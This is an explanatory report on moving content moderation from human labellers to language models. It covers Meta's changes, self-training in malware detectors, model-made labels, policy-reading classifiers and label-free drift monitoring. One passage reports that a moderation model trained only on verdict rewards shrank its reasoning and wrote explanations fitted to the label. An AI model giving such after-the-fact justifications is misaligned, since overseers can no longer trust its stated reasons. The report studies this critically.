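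Meta had already begun using language models to take posts out of review queues when it was highly confident that they broke no rule. This saves reviewers a lot of unnecessary work, but they won't produce labels that correct the models' confident mistakes unless they also check a random sample of the posts taken out of the queues.

Staff cuts went beyond contractors. Meta laid off 10% of its employees in May 2026 but called off planning for further cuts in November, Reuters reported in *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026). The number who worked on moderation is not public. The best indication comes from employees who spoke to the Guardian in November. One described "skeleton teams", some of which had lost half or two-thirds of their staff, according to the passage quoted in *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026).

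The employees also said that the AI systems struggled with nuance, especially in languages other than English, and removed posts that broke no rule. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, reports one employee's complaint that mistakes had become much harder to fix. Another had tried to contact certain teams about a problem and found that they no longer existed. Employees are well placed to know which teams have gone and how hard it is to reverse a decision, but they hear mainly about cases that went wrong, so they are less able to judge whether mistakes have become more common overall.

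One outside count points to more wrongful removals. *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) reports that the group Repro Uncensored recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, about six times as many per month. However, the count includes only takedowns the group knew of, and it may have learned of more as it became better known. Some of the accounts may also have broken Meta's rules.

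By its own figures, however, Meta is removing more violations and making fewer mistakes, which is a good case for its new system. Precision on Instagram rose from more than 87% in the third quarter of 2025 to about 92% in mid-2026, while Facebook's stayed at about 91%. The prevalence of nudity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08% over the first half of 2026, and Meta credits language models with closing gaps in enforcement.

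The weak point is how Meta measures prevalence. In March 2026 Meta said it was starting to use AI for this measurement too, and that its next reports would reflect the change. The fall in nudity appeared in the next report. If a language model misclassifies some kind of image as harmless, using similar models to moderate content and measure prevalence would leave those images up and also omit them from the prevalence figure. Meta could rule this out by publishing a prevalence figure for the same period based only on human labels.

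### Whose labels decided what was a mistake

Meta told the Guardian that in its latest tests, the AI systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans on average when enforcing against violating content, and found 10% more actual violations. Meta had reported larger gains in March, when it said its AI caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. Taken at face value, these results are a strong argument for using AI to make most decisions on individual posts.

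To count mistakes, though, somebody has to establish the correct answer for each post. When the AI removes a post that a reviewer would have left up, somebody has to judge which of them was wrong. Meta did not tell the Guardian who made those judgements.

A 13% difference is small enough that a different group of experts could reverse it. Suppose reviewers make 100 mistakes and the AI makes 87. A second group of experts then rechecks the posts on which the two disagreed and changes the official answer on seven in the reviewers' favour. The reviewers' total drops to 93 and the AI's rises to 94. Many disputed posts will be borderline, the kind on which experts disagree. The gap of more than 60% for sexual solicitation would be much harder to reverse this way.

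Meta's training method could also favour the models. According to heise, Meta trained them partly on human reviewers' past appeal decisions. That may be a good way to build a moderation system, because appeals presumably receive more careful attention than first reviews. But if the official answers in the test came from similar decisions, the models had already learned to agree with the judges. The result then shows how closely the models follow the judges' past reading of the rules, and is little evidence of how they will handle a case the judges have never considered.

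An average can also hide serious failures. If reviewers make 80 mistakes on English posts and 20 on posts in other languages, while the AI makes 57 and 30, the AI makes 13% fewer mistakes overall but 50% more outside English. Meta's claim and the employees' complaints about other languages could therefore both be correct. Results for each language and type of violation would show whether they are.

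It is also unclear which model the figures describe. Meta had been using Google's Gemini for moderation and told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark. The Financial Times's report on that switch already included the figures of 13% and 10%, and Meta gave the Guardian the same two numbers in November. Later tests may have produced identical results, but the figures may also predate the switch, in which case they are weak evidence about the system now in use.

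Employees told the Financial Times that Meta had too few measures of how well the models performed, which Meta disputes. The Oversight Board's co-chairs had asked for more evidence soon after the March announcement. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues welcomed the potential benefits but urged Meta to publish its test results, including how the systems perform in different cultures and conflict zones. They also wanted regular audits of real performance, with people involved in retraining the models. Those audits would need fresh human labels from ordinary traffic, so an organisation should cut that part of the labelers' work last.

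### The four changes compared

The table treats Meta's two changes separately, because the first cut back automation and the second cut back human review.

| | X, from 2022 | TikTok, from 2025 | Meta, 2025 | Meta, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the company cut | 30% of safety staff, 52% of its own moderators, 80% of safety engineers | Hundreds of London moderators (planned) | Automated enforcement of lesser violations | Outside reviewers (number unknown); half or two-thirds of some teams, by an employee's account |
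| What took over | Existing tools and user reports | Automated detection | User reports | Language models |
| Main figures | Child abuse material found by X: 90%, then 75%. Hateful posts: up about 50% | Automated share of removals: over 97% | Violent content on Facebook: 0.06–0.07% of views, then 0.15–0.16% | Mistakes: 13% fewer than humans. Violations found: 10% more |
| Who measured | X; university researchers | TikTok | Meta | Meta |
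| What complicates them | Banned users returned; hate rules changed | The share rises when people remove less | Labelers received new training and procedures | The judges are unknown; Meta changed models |

The staff cuts are better documented than their effects. X's cuts are the best documented because a regulator demanded exact numbers, and the fall from 90% to 75% is the strongest sign that a planned cut harmed detection. That fall is more likely to have come from losing people who searched for material and checked flags than from a lack of new labels for X's classifiers. Meta has the best evidence for replacing reviewers, but it comes from the company's own tests and can't show how the models will perform after years with fewer human decisions to learn from.

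None of these figures isolates the effect of fewer labels on classifier training, so an organisation can't cite X as proof that its classifiers will fail without labelers, or Meta as proof that they will keep working.

Meta could use the samples that people label for its prevalence figures to test whether its current classifier is keeping up as human decisions become scarcer. Every few months, it could run that classifier and one saved before the cuts on the same recent sample, and see which finds more of the violations that people identified. The test depends on people continuing to label those samples, and Meta has started to give some of that work to AI.

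## Replacing human labels with labels made by models

Meta has started to use AI for some of the labeling behind its measurements, and an organisation could go further and use it for training labels and everyday decisions. The case for labels made by models is strong, partly because human labeling is so slow.

### The case for model-made labels

*Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025), a paper by Meta researchers, describes an attempt to use fewer expert labels. According to a summary by the marketing news site PPC Land, policy teams typically start by labeling several hundred examples themselves. Expert reviewers then train for about two months before producing several hundred labels a week. Collecting several thousand good labels takes months and raises the cost about tenfold. A language model avoids these delays when a rule changes and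 can cover languages that the reviewers don't speak. It also spares people from looking at violent and abusive material all day.

Replacing frontline reviewers may also remove less human judgement than one would expect. *CoPE* (2025), which describes a small model that reads policies, points out that platforms mostly don't let these reviewers use discretion. They follow rules that are as clear-cut as possible, so that different people reach the same answer, and a separate team handles the exceptions.

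Human labels are noisy, too. For *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), researchers relabeled posts from the social network Bluesky. Of the posts that Bluesky's moderation service had labeled harmful, they judged only 83.7% unsafe. Some of the disagreement may come from the researchers' own errors, since two of them labeled each post independently and did not always agree. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.813 out of 1.

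The quality of a person's labels can change within hours. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites an earlier study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, who correctly cleared 82.74% of healthy cases early in the morning and 71.70% late in the morning. Mou and colleagues also found nine people on an image-labeling project who had passed its attention checks, but whose accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points between the first and second halves of a session. In a large project, a few drops of that size could happen by chance.

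Their remedy is a program that tracks an expert's recent accuracy and sends them fewer items when it drops. It worked in tests with simulated experts. But the program needs someone to verify some of the expert's answers, so it still depends on reliable labels.

Model-made labels therefore only have to be as good as those tired people produce, not perfect. Meta's own tests, described in the previous section, suggest that its AI already meets this standard. Other organisations' results will depend on how they produce the labels.

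### Training a classifier on its own predictions

The cheapest substitute for human labels is the classifier's own output. Every week or month, the classifier scores new items. The team keeps those with very high or very low scores, uses the classifier's predictions as their labels, and retrains the classifier with them added. Malware researchers call these labels pseudo-labels. The team hopes new features will appear alongside familiar ones. If a seller names a drug and adds a new emoji, the classifier recognises the name, labels the post a violation, and can learn the emoji from it.

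In *DroidEvolver*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2019) built an Android malware detector that updated itself this way. As *MORPH* (2024) explains, the detector combined the scores of five simple models and left out any that had drifted away from the rest. Xu and colleagues trained it on 6,286 apps from 2011 and reported an F1 of 0.953, which fell by about 0.01 a year over the next five years without new human labels.

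That result did not hold up when Kan, Pendlebury and colleagues removed several biases from the original test (*Investigating Labelless Drift Adaptation for Malware Detection*, 2021). The detector's performance soon deteriorated as it trained on its own mistakes, a problem they call self-poisoning.

One of the biases was an unrealistically high share of malware. *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection* (Chen, Ding and Wagner, 2023) reports that about half of the apps in the original dataset were malicious, compared with 6% in AndroZoo, a large collection of Android apps. Suppose a detector catches 90% of malware and wrongly flags 5% of harmless apps. About 95% of its malware labels are right if half of all apps are malware, but only about 53% are right if 6% are. In the second case, the detector would be training on almost as many wrong malware labels as right ones.

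Missed violations can also make a classifier worse. Suppose that 4,000 of each day's violations on the imaginary platform from earlier sections use new slang that the classifier mostly fails to recognise. The team retrains the classifier only on posts that it scores confidently. The table gives invented figures for one day's slang posts at each stage.

| | Confidently labeled violations | Confidently labeled harmless | Unsure, left out | Labels that are right |
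|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 800 | 2,000 | 1,200 | 29% |
| After one retraining | 500 | 2,700 | 800 | 16% |
| After two | 200 | 3,400 | 400 | 6% |

All 4,000 posts are violations, so every "harmless" label is wrong. The first batch contains 2,000 wrong labels and 800 right ones, so the classifier learns that the slang is usually harmless, and its next batch is even worse. The share of slang posts that it scores confidently also rises, from 70% to 90%, so a manager who watched only its confidence would think it was getting better at judging the slang.

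If the classifier had begun with 2,000 right labels and 800 wrong ones, the same process would probably have improved it. Self-training tends to strengthen whichever verdict is more common at the start. This tendency helps explain why self-training worked so well for Piet and colleagues' jailbreak detector, which faced mostly gradual changes, and why that detector still failed on completely new attacks.

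### Attempts to prevent self-poisoning

In *ADAPT*, Alam, Piplai and Rastogi (2025) try to keep wrong labels out of the training data by requiring more confidence to label a program harmless than to label it malware (0.97 versus 0.70 in one set-up). They do this because malware writers try to make their programs look harmless, while people who write harmless programs have no reason to make them look malicious. The method also creates altered copies of programs, keeping only those on which the classifier's verdict stays the same, and blends pairs of examples to make the classifier less overconfident. Every retraining includes the original human labels.

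The table gives average F1 scores. All the columns use the same type of classifier except DroidEvolver++, the improved version of DroidEvolver that Kan and colleagues proposed.

| Test data | Frozen | DroidEvolver++ | ADAPT | Retrained with true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Android apps, 2020–21 | 0.449 | 0.347 | 0.571 | 0.683 |
| Android apps, 2013–18 | 0.665 | 0.423 | 0.732 | 0.855 |
| Windows programs, 2020 | 0.992 | 0.908 | 0.996 | 0.996 |
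| Windows programs, 2018 | 0.923 | 0.769 | 0.935 | 0.931 |
| PDF files, 2012 | 0.979 | 0.608 | 0.986 | 0.992 |

DroidEvolver++ did worse than the frozen classifier on all five datasets, although its simpler models may explain some of the gap. ADAPT did better than the frozen classifier on all five. But on the two Android datasets, where the frozen classifier had the most room to improve, ADAPT achieved only about half of the improvement from true labels on one and a third on the other. ADAPT also relied on some later labels, because the researchers chose its settings using labeled data from the six months after the training year.

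A few human labels helped more than self-training alone. With labels for 50 randomly chosen apps each month, out of roughly 1,200 in one Android dataset and 2,900 in the other, the same type of classifier scored 0.625 and 0.792. With labels for the 50 apps it was least certain about, it scored 0.813 and 0.887. Adding ADAPT's self-training to those 50 labels raised the scores by less than 0.01. The exact gaps are unreliable, since the researchers tuned this experiment separately and 50 labels a month unexpectedly beat retraining with all the true labels. Still, an organisation that can afford even 50 labels a month has little reason to rely on self-training alone.

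Other researchers have changed how the labels are made. *LFreeDA* (2025) looks for features that old labeled programs share with new unlabeled ones, and avoids the repeated rounds of self-training in which errors build up. *SEED* (2026) combines unlabeled programs with a limited number of human labels. SEED's approach seems safer, because human labels can correct a mistake that the classifier is confident about.

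### What Trident saves

Trident, the malware detector that performed as well after a year without retraining, doesn't train on its own verdicts. Saul and colleagues began with one month of labeled data, consisting of 4,307 malicious programs and 7,006 harmless ones. They also had records of what each program did in a sandbox, an isolated computer for running suspicious software. Google's Gemini model read the record of each malicious program and wrote rules to detect its suspicious behaviour, producing 13,998 rules. The team discarded every rule that flagged any of the harmless programs, and 8,648 rules remained after this and some technical checks.

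The labeled harmless programs were essential. When Gemini judged a sample of programs directly, it caught 96.2% of the malware but also flagged 8.8% of the harmless programs. It called one legitimate program malware partly because the program changed the computer's internet proxy settings. When the researchers turned this reason into a rule, the rule flagged 158 of the 7,006 harmless programs, so they rejected it.

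Trident takes a majority vote among the rules, Gemini and a conventional classifier. It caught 96.4% of malware over the following year and wrongly flagged 0.03% of harmless programs. The conventional classifier alone caught 95.8% and wrongly flagged 0.08%, even though the team retrained it every month with new labels for 1% of the previous month's programs.

Trident therefore reduces the need for new training labels, at least for a year. But 1% of a month's programs in this dataset is only about 66, so Trident started with more than 11,000 labels and saved fewer than 800 over the year. An organisation that already has a large labeled collection and struggles to keep analysts would benefit most.

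The programs date from 2019 and 2020, so Gemini's training data may have included information about them. To check whether this affected the result, Saul and colleagues collected malware from 2026, more than a year after Gemini's training data ends. They had a version of Gemini write rules from 4,307 samples and tested the rules on 589 others. The rules caught 93.9%, close to the 94.2% in the main test, so memorisation probably doesn't explain the result. However, both sets of samples came from the same recent collection, so this experiment can't show how well the rules would work on later malware. It also included no new harmless programs, so it can't show how many the rules would wrongly flag.

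I don't expect the same durability in hate speech, because an insult can change completely and still hurt its target. Malware has to do something harmful to be useful to its author, and the ways of doing that change more slowly than the code.

### Having a stronger model label the data

A large language model is expensive to run on every post, so a team can have it label a sample and train a smaller, faster classifier on those labels. When the rule changes, the team edits the instructions, has the large model relabel the sample, and retrains the small classifier. Alfano and colleagues trained their probe for cyberattack requests on labels made by a large language model.

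The small classifier also learns the large model's mistakes. Suppose the large model labels a sample containing 10,000 violations and misses 1,000 of them, all sarcastic. The small classifier learns to catch 95% of the violations that the large model found and none of the sarcastic ones. Its true recall is 85.5%, but the team will measure 95% if it tests the classifier against more labels from the large model.

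Majority voting removes some human errors, but it can't remove an error that every voter makes. If three people each mislabel 10% of items independently, the majority is wrong on 2.8%, but if three models all mislabel the same 10%, the majority is wrong on the full 10%. *Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance* (2026), which describes a system already in use, reports that a second or third model often repeats the first one's label, so the team brings in people to interrupt this repetition.

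*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) reports results more favourable to voting. In two policy areas, a panel of three model-made labels found more violations and wrongly flagged fewer harmless items than a single model typically did. The panel closed most, but not all, of the gap between a single model and a single human reviewer. These results temper Meta's figures by showing that models do not yet beat ordinary reviewers everywhere.

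The short-video team uses the labeling model in two ways, which carry different risks. In the first, the team accepts the model's label whenever the model is highly confident. Otherwise a person labels the video too, and if the person and the model disagree, a second person decides. Suppose the model is confident on 800 of 1,000 videos, and the first person disagrees with it on 50 of the other 200. People then make 250 judgements instead of 1,000. But if 3% of the confident labels are wrong, 24 wrong labels enter the training data unchecked.

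In the other arrangement, a model replaces one of the two people who used to label each video. This saves at most about half of the human work, but a person still sees every video and can contradict the model. It is therefore a better choice for rules where a confident mistake by the model could do serious harm.

Any labeling model can mislabel text that refers to recent events, because its training data ends at some date. Suppose a place name becomes a taunt after a massacre there. A model trained before the massacre may label the taunt as an ordinary mention of the place, and the small classifier will then learn from thousands of examples with the same mistake. Someone who follows the news has to add the new meaning to the labeling model's instructions.

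### Having a model read the policy

A model that reads a written policy, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, needs no training examples for a new rule. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends that the policy include instructions, definitions, descriptions of what does and doesn't break the rule, and four to six labeled borderline examples. A new rule therefore still needs a few human labels, but far fewer than the 60,000 OpenAI used from its own traffic for its 2022 classifier.

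OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports an internal test in which each item came with several policies, and a model had to classify the item correctly under all of them. The 120b model succeeded on 46.3% of items, OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-5 Thinking on 43.2%, and the company's internal policy-reading model on 52.2%. The 120b model also scored an F1 of 0.829 on the moderation examples that OpenAI published in 2022 and 0.793 on ToxicChat, a public set of chatbot requests.

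The internal test understates how useful the models are for many purposes, because an item counts as wrong if the model makes a mistake on even one policy. A platform can tolerate some confusion about which rule a post broke if it only needs to decide whether to remove the post, but not if it has to tell the user which rule applied.

*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tests which policies are hardest to apply, using similarly strict scoring. Models were given 1,000 chatbot conversations, each with three policies of increasing difficulty. The table shows the share of cases in which a model identified exactly the broken rules.

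| | Separate rules | With exceptions and conditions | With invented concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of rules | 16.1 | 28.7 | 33.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.1% | 30.4% | 13.7% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (larger), whole policy at once | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (larger), one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

Part of the decline occurs because longer policies give the model more chances to make a mistake. If errors were independent, GPT-5.5's scores would mean it misjudged about 4% of individual rules in the first two columns and 6% in the third. On that rough estimate, exceptions hardly raised its error rate per rule, but unfamiliar concepts raised it by more than half.

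The policies with invented concepts are the best available test of how models handle rules newer than their training, because the models could not rely on anything they had learned about similar rules. Most real policy changes use familiar ideas, so these scores probably understate how well a model would apply a real change. Some of the apparent errors may also be errors in the answer key, which language models produced, although experts agreed with it more than 90% of the time in a sample.

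Zhang and colleagues found two common mistakes that would matter on a social network. Models sometimes treated a statement that the speaker was quoting or rejecting as the speaker's own view. They also applied exceptions because one phrase seemed to fit, but missed context that ruled the exception out. A platform that allows people to quote hate speech to condemn it should test for both mistakes.

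Sending gpt-oss-safeguard one rule at a time helped a lot on policies with exceptions. This fits OpenAI's advice that policies of 400 to 600 tokens (roughly 300 to 450 English words) seem to work best, and that adding more policies slightly lowers accuracy. However, the model then has to run many times for each item.

The computing power that policy-reading models need can also bring back the dependence on labels. In some recent launches, OpenAI spent as much as 16% of its total computing power on this kind of safety reasoning. To reduce that use, it has small trained classifiers decide which items the policy-reading model should examine. If the small classifier passes on 90% of violations and the policy-reading model catches 90% of those, together they catch 81%. If the small classifier goes out of date and passes on only 70%, they catch 63%, and even a perfect policy-reading model would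 catch only 70%. An organisation that dismisses its labelers after buying a policy-reading model may still rely on a small classifier that is no longer updated.

### How few expert labels can be enough

Meta's researchers used reinforcement learning to reduce the number of labels needed to specialise a general language model. The model generated several answers with reasoning for each example and received a reward for each verdict that matched the expert's label. According to PPC Land, training this way on a few hundred labels often worked as well as ordinary training on tens of thousands.

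In one experiment, researchers ran a model several times on each of 677 labeled examples before training it. The model was always right on 540, inconsistent on 61 and always wrong on 76. Training on only the 61 inconsistent examples worked about as well as ordinary training on the full dataset. This reduces the labeling work, because a team can find the inconsistent examples without labels and then have people label only those.

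But a team that did this would never discover the 76 examples, 11% of the total, on which the model was consistently wrong. Removing them improved training, perhaps because they were mislabeled or too confusing to learn from. But some may have been violations that the model would keep missing. To check for these, a person has to label a random sample of the examples that the model answers consistently.

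The model's explanations can't replace that check. When the model was rewarded only for correct verdicts, its reasoning shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50, and it increasingly produced explanations to fit the label. The researchers restored longer reasoning by also rewarding length and quality, but a convincing explanation can still accompany a wrong verdict.

There is little evidence about how well these models classify content in different languages. OpenAI tested gpt-oss-safeguard in 14 languages, but it used general exam questions and warns that the results do not directly measure classification. At the highest reasoning setting, the larger model answered 85.3% of questions correctly in Spanish, 72.7% in Swahili and 60.2% in Yoruba. The gap between Spanish and Yoruba is large enough to justify testing moderation separately in Yoruba before dismissing the people who can label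 Yoruba content.

Results can also differ between kinds of harm, and OpenAI still suggests a dedicated classifier for some of the more complex risks. It therefore makes sense to decide whether to replace labelers separately for each rule in each language.

### The work that stays with people

The policy is harder to write when a model will apply it. OpenAI's guide advises against words like "generally" and "usually", and recommends stating which rule takes priority when two conflict. Ready-made policies can help, such as those in OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026), which work with gpt-oss-safeguard. But an organisation still has to decide whether those policies allow and forbid what it wants.

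People also have to decide the cases that the policy doesn't settle. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) recommends giving easy cases to models and leaving those that need judgement to people, with a model pointing out the relevant passages and policy clauses. Unless someone adds these decisions to the policy or its examples, people will have to keep deciding the same questions.

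The reference set is the human work that an organisation most needs to keep, because it is the evidence that the labeling model works. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* tests a labeling model against expert labels before using it for a new metric. It also compares the model's prevalence figures with figures from a majority vote of three people, and sets a limit for each policy on how far the two may differ.

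The team repeats the test on fresh expert labels, because the policy, the content or the model may have changed. Model-made labels can supplement a small human sample, but there is a statistical limit to how many human test labels they can replace.

Experts should label the reference set without seeing the model's labels. Otherwise some will adopt those labels on borderline items, and the model will score well partly because it influenced the answers.

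## Noticing decay when few or no labels arrive

An organisation that stops collecting human labels has to judge its classifier by the numbers it still has, the most obvious being the daily count of flags. That count can fall either because abuse is declining or because the classifier is missing more of it. If recall on the imaginary platform from earlier sections falls from 80% to 60% and precision stays at 90%, daily flags fall from 8,889 to 6,667, while missed violations double to 4,000.

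The number of blocks can also stay level while misses rise because, as Sandoval and Topcu point out, harmful content that a classifier misses appears as permitted traffic.

### Changes in the inputs and scores

The simplest alternative is to compare this week's items, or the classifier's scores for them, with those from a period when the classifier worked well. Many companies make this comparison with the population stability index (PSI). The team sorts items into groups, for example by score. It multiplies the change in each group's share of items by the logarithm of the ratio of the new share to the old, then adds up the results. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) describes a common rule of thumb that a PSI above 0.2 means drift.

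That rule is useless where violations are rare. If the imaginary platform sorts its items into flagged and unflagged, the drop from 8,889 flags to 6,667 gives a PSI of about 0.00006, roughly 1/3,000 of the limit. Using more groups would help only a little, because the drop involves only about 2,000 items in 10 million. The team would do better to calculate the index for a narrow part of the traffic, such as posts that mention prices and delivery.

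Input tests also raise alarms when nothing is wrong. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) points out that tests on individual features don't measure the model's performance, so a harmless change can lead to needless retraining. Testing more features makes false alarms more likely. If a team tests 22 independent features and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about two in three.

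*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) tracked 22 features of a simulated mental-health dataset. Alerts appeared before the drift began and were unrelated to its size. Precision fell from 0.78 to below 0.70, and none of the label-free monitors gave a reliable warning.

Changes in scores are more relevant than changes in inputs, because some input changes make no difference to the classifier. But to interpret a change in scores, the team has to assume what caused it. If the classifier still flags the same share of violations and the same share of harmless posts, 6,667 flags mean that the platform now has about 7,200 violations a day and the classifier misses about 1,400 of them. If violations are as common as before and precision is still 90%, the classifier misses 4,000 a day. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution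 Performance* that no method can estimate accuracy correctly under every kind of drift, because the same unlabeled data can fit several explanations.

### Disagreement and confidence

Classifiers that learned from the same labels in slightly different ways tend to agree on familiar items and disagree more on unfamiliar ones. In *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) use this pattern to warn that a classifier may be failing. Their program generates many slight variants of the classifier and finds the one that disagrees with the original most often. It repeats this on many samples of old data to establish a normal level of disagreement. If disagreement on new data exceeds that in, say, 95% of the old samples, the program raises an alarm. The researchers tested the method on medical data and images, not on moderation.

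This alarm will fail if every variant makes the same mistake, and variants trained on the same old labels are likely to miss the same new slang. A trained classifier and a language model given the written policy make a better pair, since they learned from different data. Even then, a person has to read some of the items they disagree on to find out which one is wrong.

Another approach estimates accuracy from the classifier's confidence. Suppose a classifier gets 90% of a labeled set right. Garg and colleagues find the level of confidence that 90% of those items exceed, say 0.7. If only 84% of this month's items exceed 0.7, they estimate that accuracy has fallen to 84%. In their tests, these estimates were two to four times closer to the true accuracy than those from earlier methods.

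Average confidence is a poor estimate of accuracy when a classifier makes confident mistakes. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained toxicity classifiers on embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent text, then added random noise to the embeddings to imitate a model update. Accuracy fell to 51.7%, barely better than guessing on their balanced data, but average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73. A team using average confidence to estimate accuracy would have been 21 percentage points too optimistic.

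Random noise only crudely imitates a real update, and the experiment used a lot of it. The paper equates the noise level at which the classifiers failed with a rotation of about one degree, but by its own formula, independent noise of that size in 896 dimensions would rotate an embedding by about 30 degrees. Duan's tests of unchanged probes suggest that real updates may do much less damage. The experiment still shows that confidence can stay high after a classifier has almost stopped working.

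Accuracy also changes little when a classifier misses more violations, because violations are rare. On the imaginary platform, the fall in recall lowers accuracy only from 99.97% to 99.95%, and an estimate based on confidence is unlikely to be precise enough to detect that difference.

### A change that no label-free signal can detect

Suppose a small forum gets the same mix of 100 posts every day, and its classifier flags any post that scores above 0.5. Between March and April, a news story turns the clown emoji into a slur, but people use it as often as before and in the same sentences.

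| Posts each day | Score | Correct label in March | Correct label in April |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 ordinary posts | 0.1 | Harmless | Harmless |
| 10 threats | 0.9 | Violation | Violation |
| 10 posts with a clown emoji | 0.2 | Harmless | Violation |

Recall falls from 100% to 50%, but the posts have not changed, so neither have the scores, the classifier's confidence or the outputs of any other frozen model. Any alarm that uses only the posts and these outputs, however sophisticated, is as likely to go off in April as in March. If its false alarm rate in March was 5%, its chance of detecting the new slur in April is also 5%.

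Solozobov tested this case on 1.37 million loans by changing only the record of which loans went bad. Four label-free monitors, covering inputs, scores and confidence, showed exactly zero change. Because the monitors don't use that record, no other result was possible, so the test illustrates the argument but adds little evidence for it.

In practice, meaning rarely changes without the inputs changing too. A new slur, for example, usually spreads and appears beside new names. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) notes that label-free methods can detect this mixed kind of drift. They may still miss it if they measure the wrong thing. In *Conformal Blindness*, Hallberg Szabadváry (2026) constructs a massive shift in the data that leaves the statistic behind one standard alarm unchanged.

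### Watching the harmful part of the traffic

Looking at all the text together can hide a change in the small part that matters. The system in *DriftGuard* therefore compares new comments with old ones in several ways and calls for an update if any of the measured differences exceeds its limit. *DriftGuard* tests the system on comments from news sites (Civil Comments), using a classifier trained on earlier years and tested on 2017. It also tests a classifier trained on ordinary toxic comments against DynaHate, a collection of hate speech that people wrote to be difficult for classifiers. The table shows the main results.

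| What it compares | Needs human labels | Civil Comments | DynaHate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter patterns in all the text (limit 0.30) | No | 0.078, no alarm | 0.280, no alarm |
| The classifier's uncertainty | No | +0.007, no alarm | +0.219, alarm |
| Average toxicity score | No | −0.001, no alarm | +0.141, alarm |
| Share of comments that attack an identity group | Yes | +3.3 points, alarm | Not available |
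| Share of comments that are toxic and missed | Yes | +1.2 points, alarm | +13.1 points, alarm |

On Civil Comments, only the monitors that used human labels went off. This is a reason to watch specific harms, as the paper argues, but the decline was small. If the older sample was about half toxic, like the 2017 sample, recall fell only from about 87% to 84.5%, and missing a drop of that size doesn't necessarily make a monitor bad.

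On DynaHate, where recall was 71%, the score monitors went off without any labels. Part of the rise in scores may have come from a larger share of hateful posts rather than from the classifier's failures. The test of letter patterns fell just short of its limit and would have gone off if the limit had been slightly lower.

Each update trained the classifier on 800 labeled comments, which raised recall from 71% to 85% on DynaHate and from 84.5% to 87.8% on Civil Comments. But the system picks many of those comments because they are toxic and scored low, so it needs labels before it can choose. For DynaHate it chose from a pool of 3,000 labeled comments, half of them reserved for setting the threshold. An organisation would therefore need far more than 800 labels to repeat this.

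### Estimating when the classifier is right

Regime-Conditional Verification, the system that Sandoval and Topcu built around Llama Guard 3, tries to detect the classifier's mistakes directly. One probe estimates how likely each "safe" verdict is to be wrong, and another does the same for "unsafe" verdicts. Separate probes help because a wrong "safe" verdict is always a missed violation, while a wrong "unsafe" verdict always blocks something harmless. The system raises an alarm when doubtful verdicts of either kind stay more frequent than they were in normal traffic.

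The probes read the classifier's internal state, which contains more information than its final score. On one dataset, they caught 70% of the unsafe items that Llama Guard had passed. Similar probes given only the score caught 22%, because Llama Guard had confidently rated many of the violations it missed as safe.

To test the alarm, the researchers mixed an unfamiliar category of harm into recorded traffic and raised its share steadily from zero to 30% over 19,000 items. They ran this 100 times with different categories and samples, and counted false alarms on 90 streams with no new harm.

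| Alarm | New harm detected | Share of traffic when the alarm went off (median) | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regime-Conditional Verification | 100 of 100 | 11.5% | 14 of 90 |
| Plain comparison of scores | 100 of 100 | 13.4% | 0 of 90 |
| Confidence method of Garg and colleagues, adapted | Not reported | Not reported | 90 of 90 |

The confidence method failed because the share of low-confidence items in ordinary traffic had risen from 6.1% to 7.3%, which was enough to set it off every time. The plain comparison of scores did nearly as well as the probes and raised no false alarms. As an alarm, the probes are only modestly faster. They are attractive mainly because the team can also use them to correct verdicts, and retraining them takes few resources.

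Neither successful alarm would help the imaginary platform if applied to all posts together, because 11.5% of the platform's traffic is 1.15 million posts a day, more than a hundred times the number of violations. These alarms suit streams in which one kind of harm can become common, such as chatbot requests that another filter has already marked as suspicious.

The system also needs many labels. Sandoval and Topcu used about 10,000 items labeled by a small language model, and responding to each alarm took up to 1,500 more, spread over up to four repair attempts. The probes' estimate of the error rate is reliable only while the probes suit the current traffic, or, as the paper puts it, "within calibration, not through drift". A team can therefore use an alarm to decide when to collect labels, but can't use the estimate in place of those labels.

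### Retraining only when an alarm goes off

If alarms work, an organisation could retrain when they go off instead of on a fixed schedule. Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues tested this in *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026), using 23,190 malicious Android programs from five families. They put each family's programs in date order, divided them into batches of 50, and trained classifiers to tell one family from another. Their best alarm learned what most programs in a batch looked like, then counted how many in the next batch did not fit that pattern. A large enough change in the count triggered retraining.

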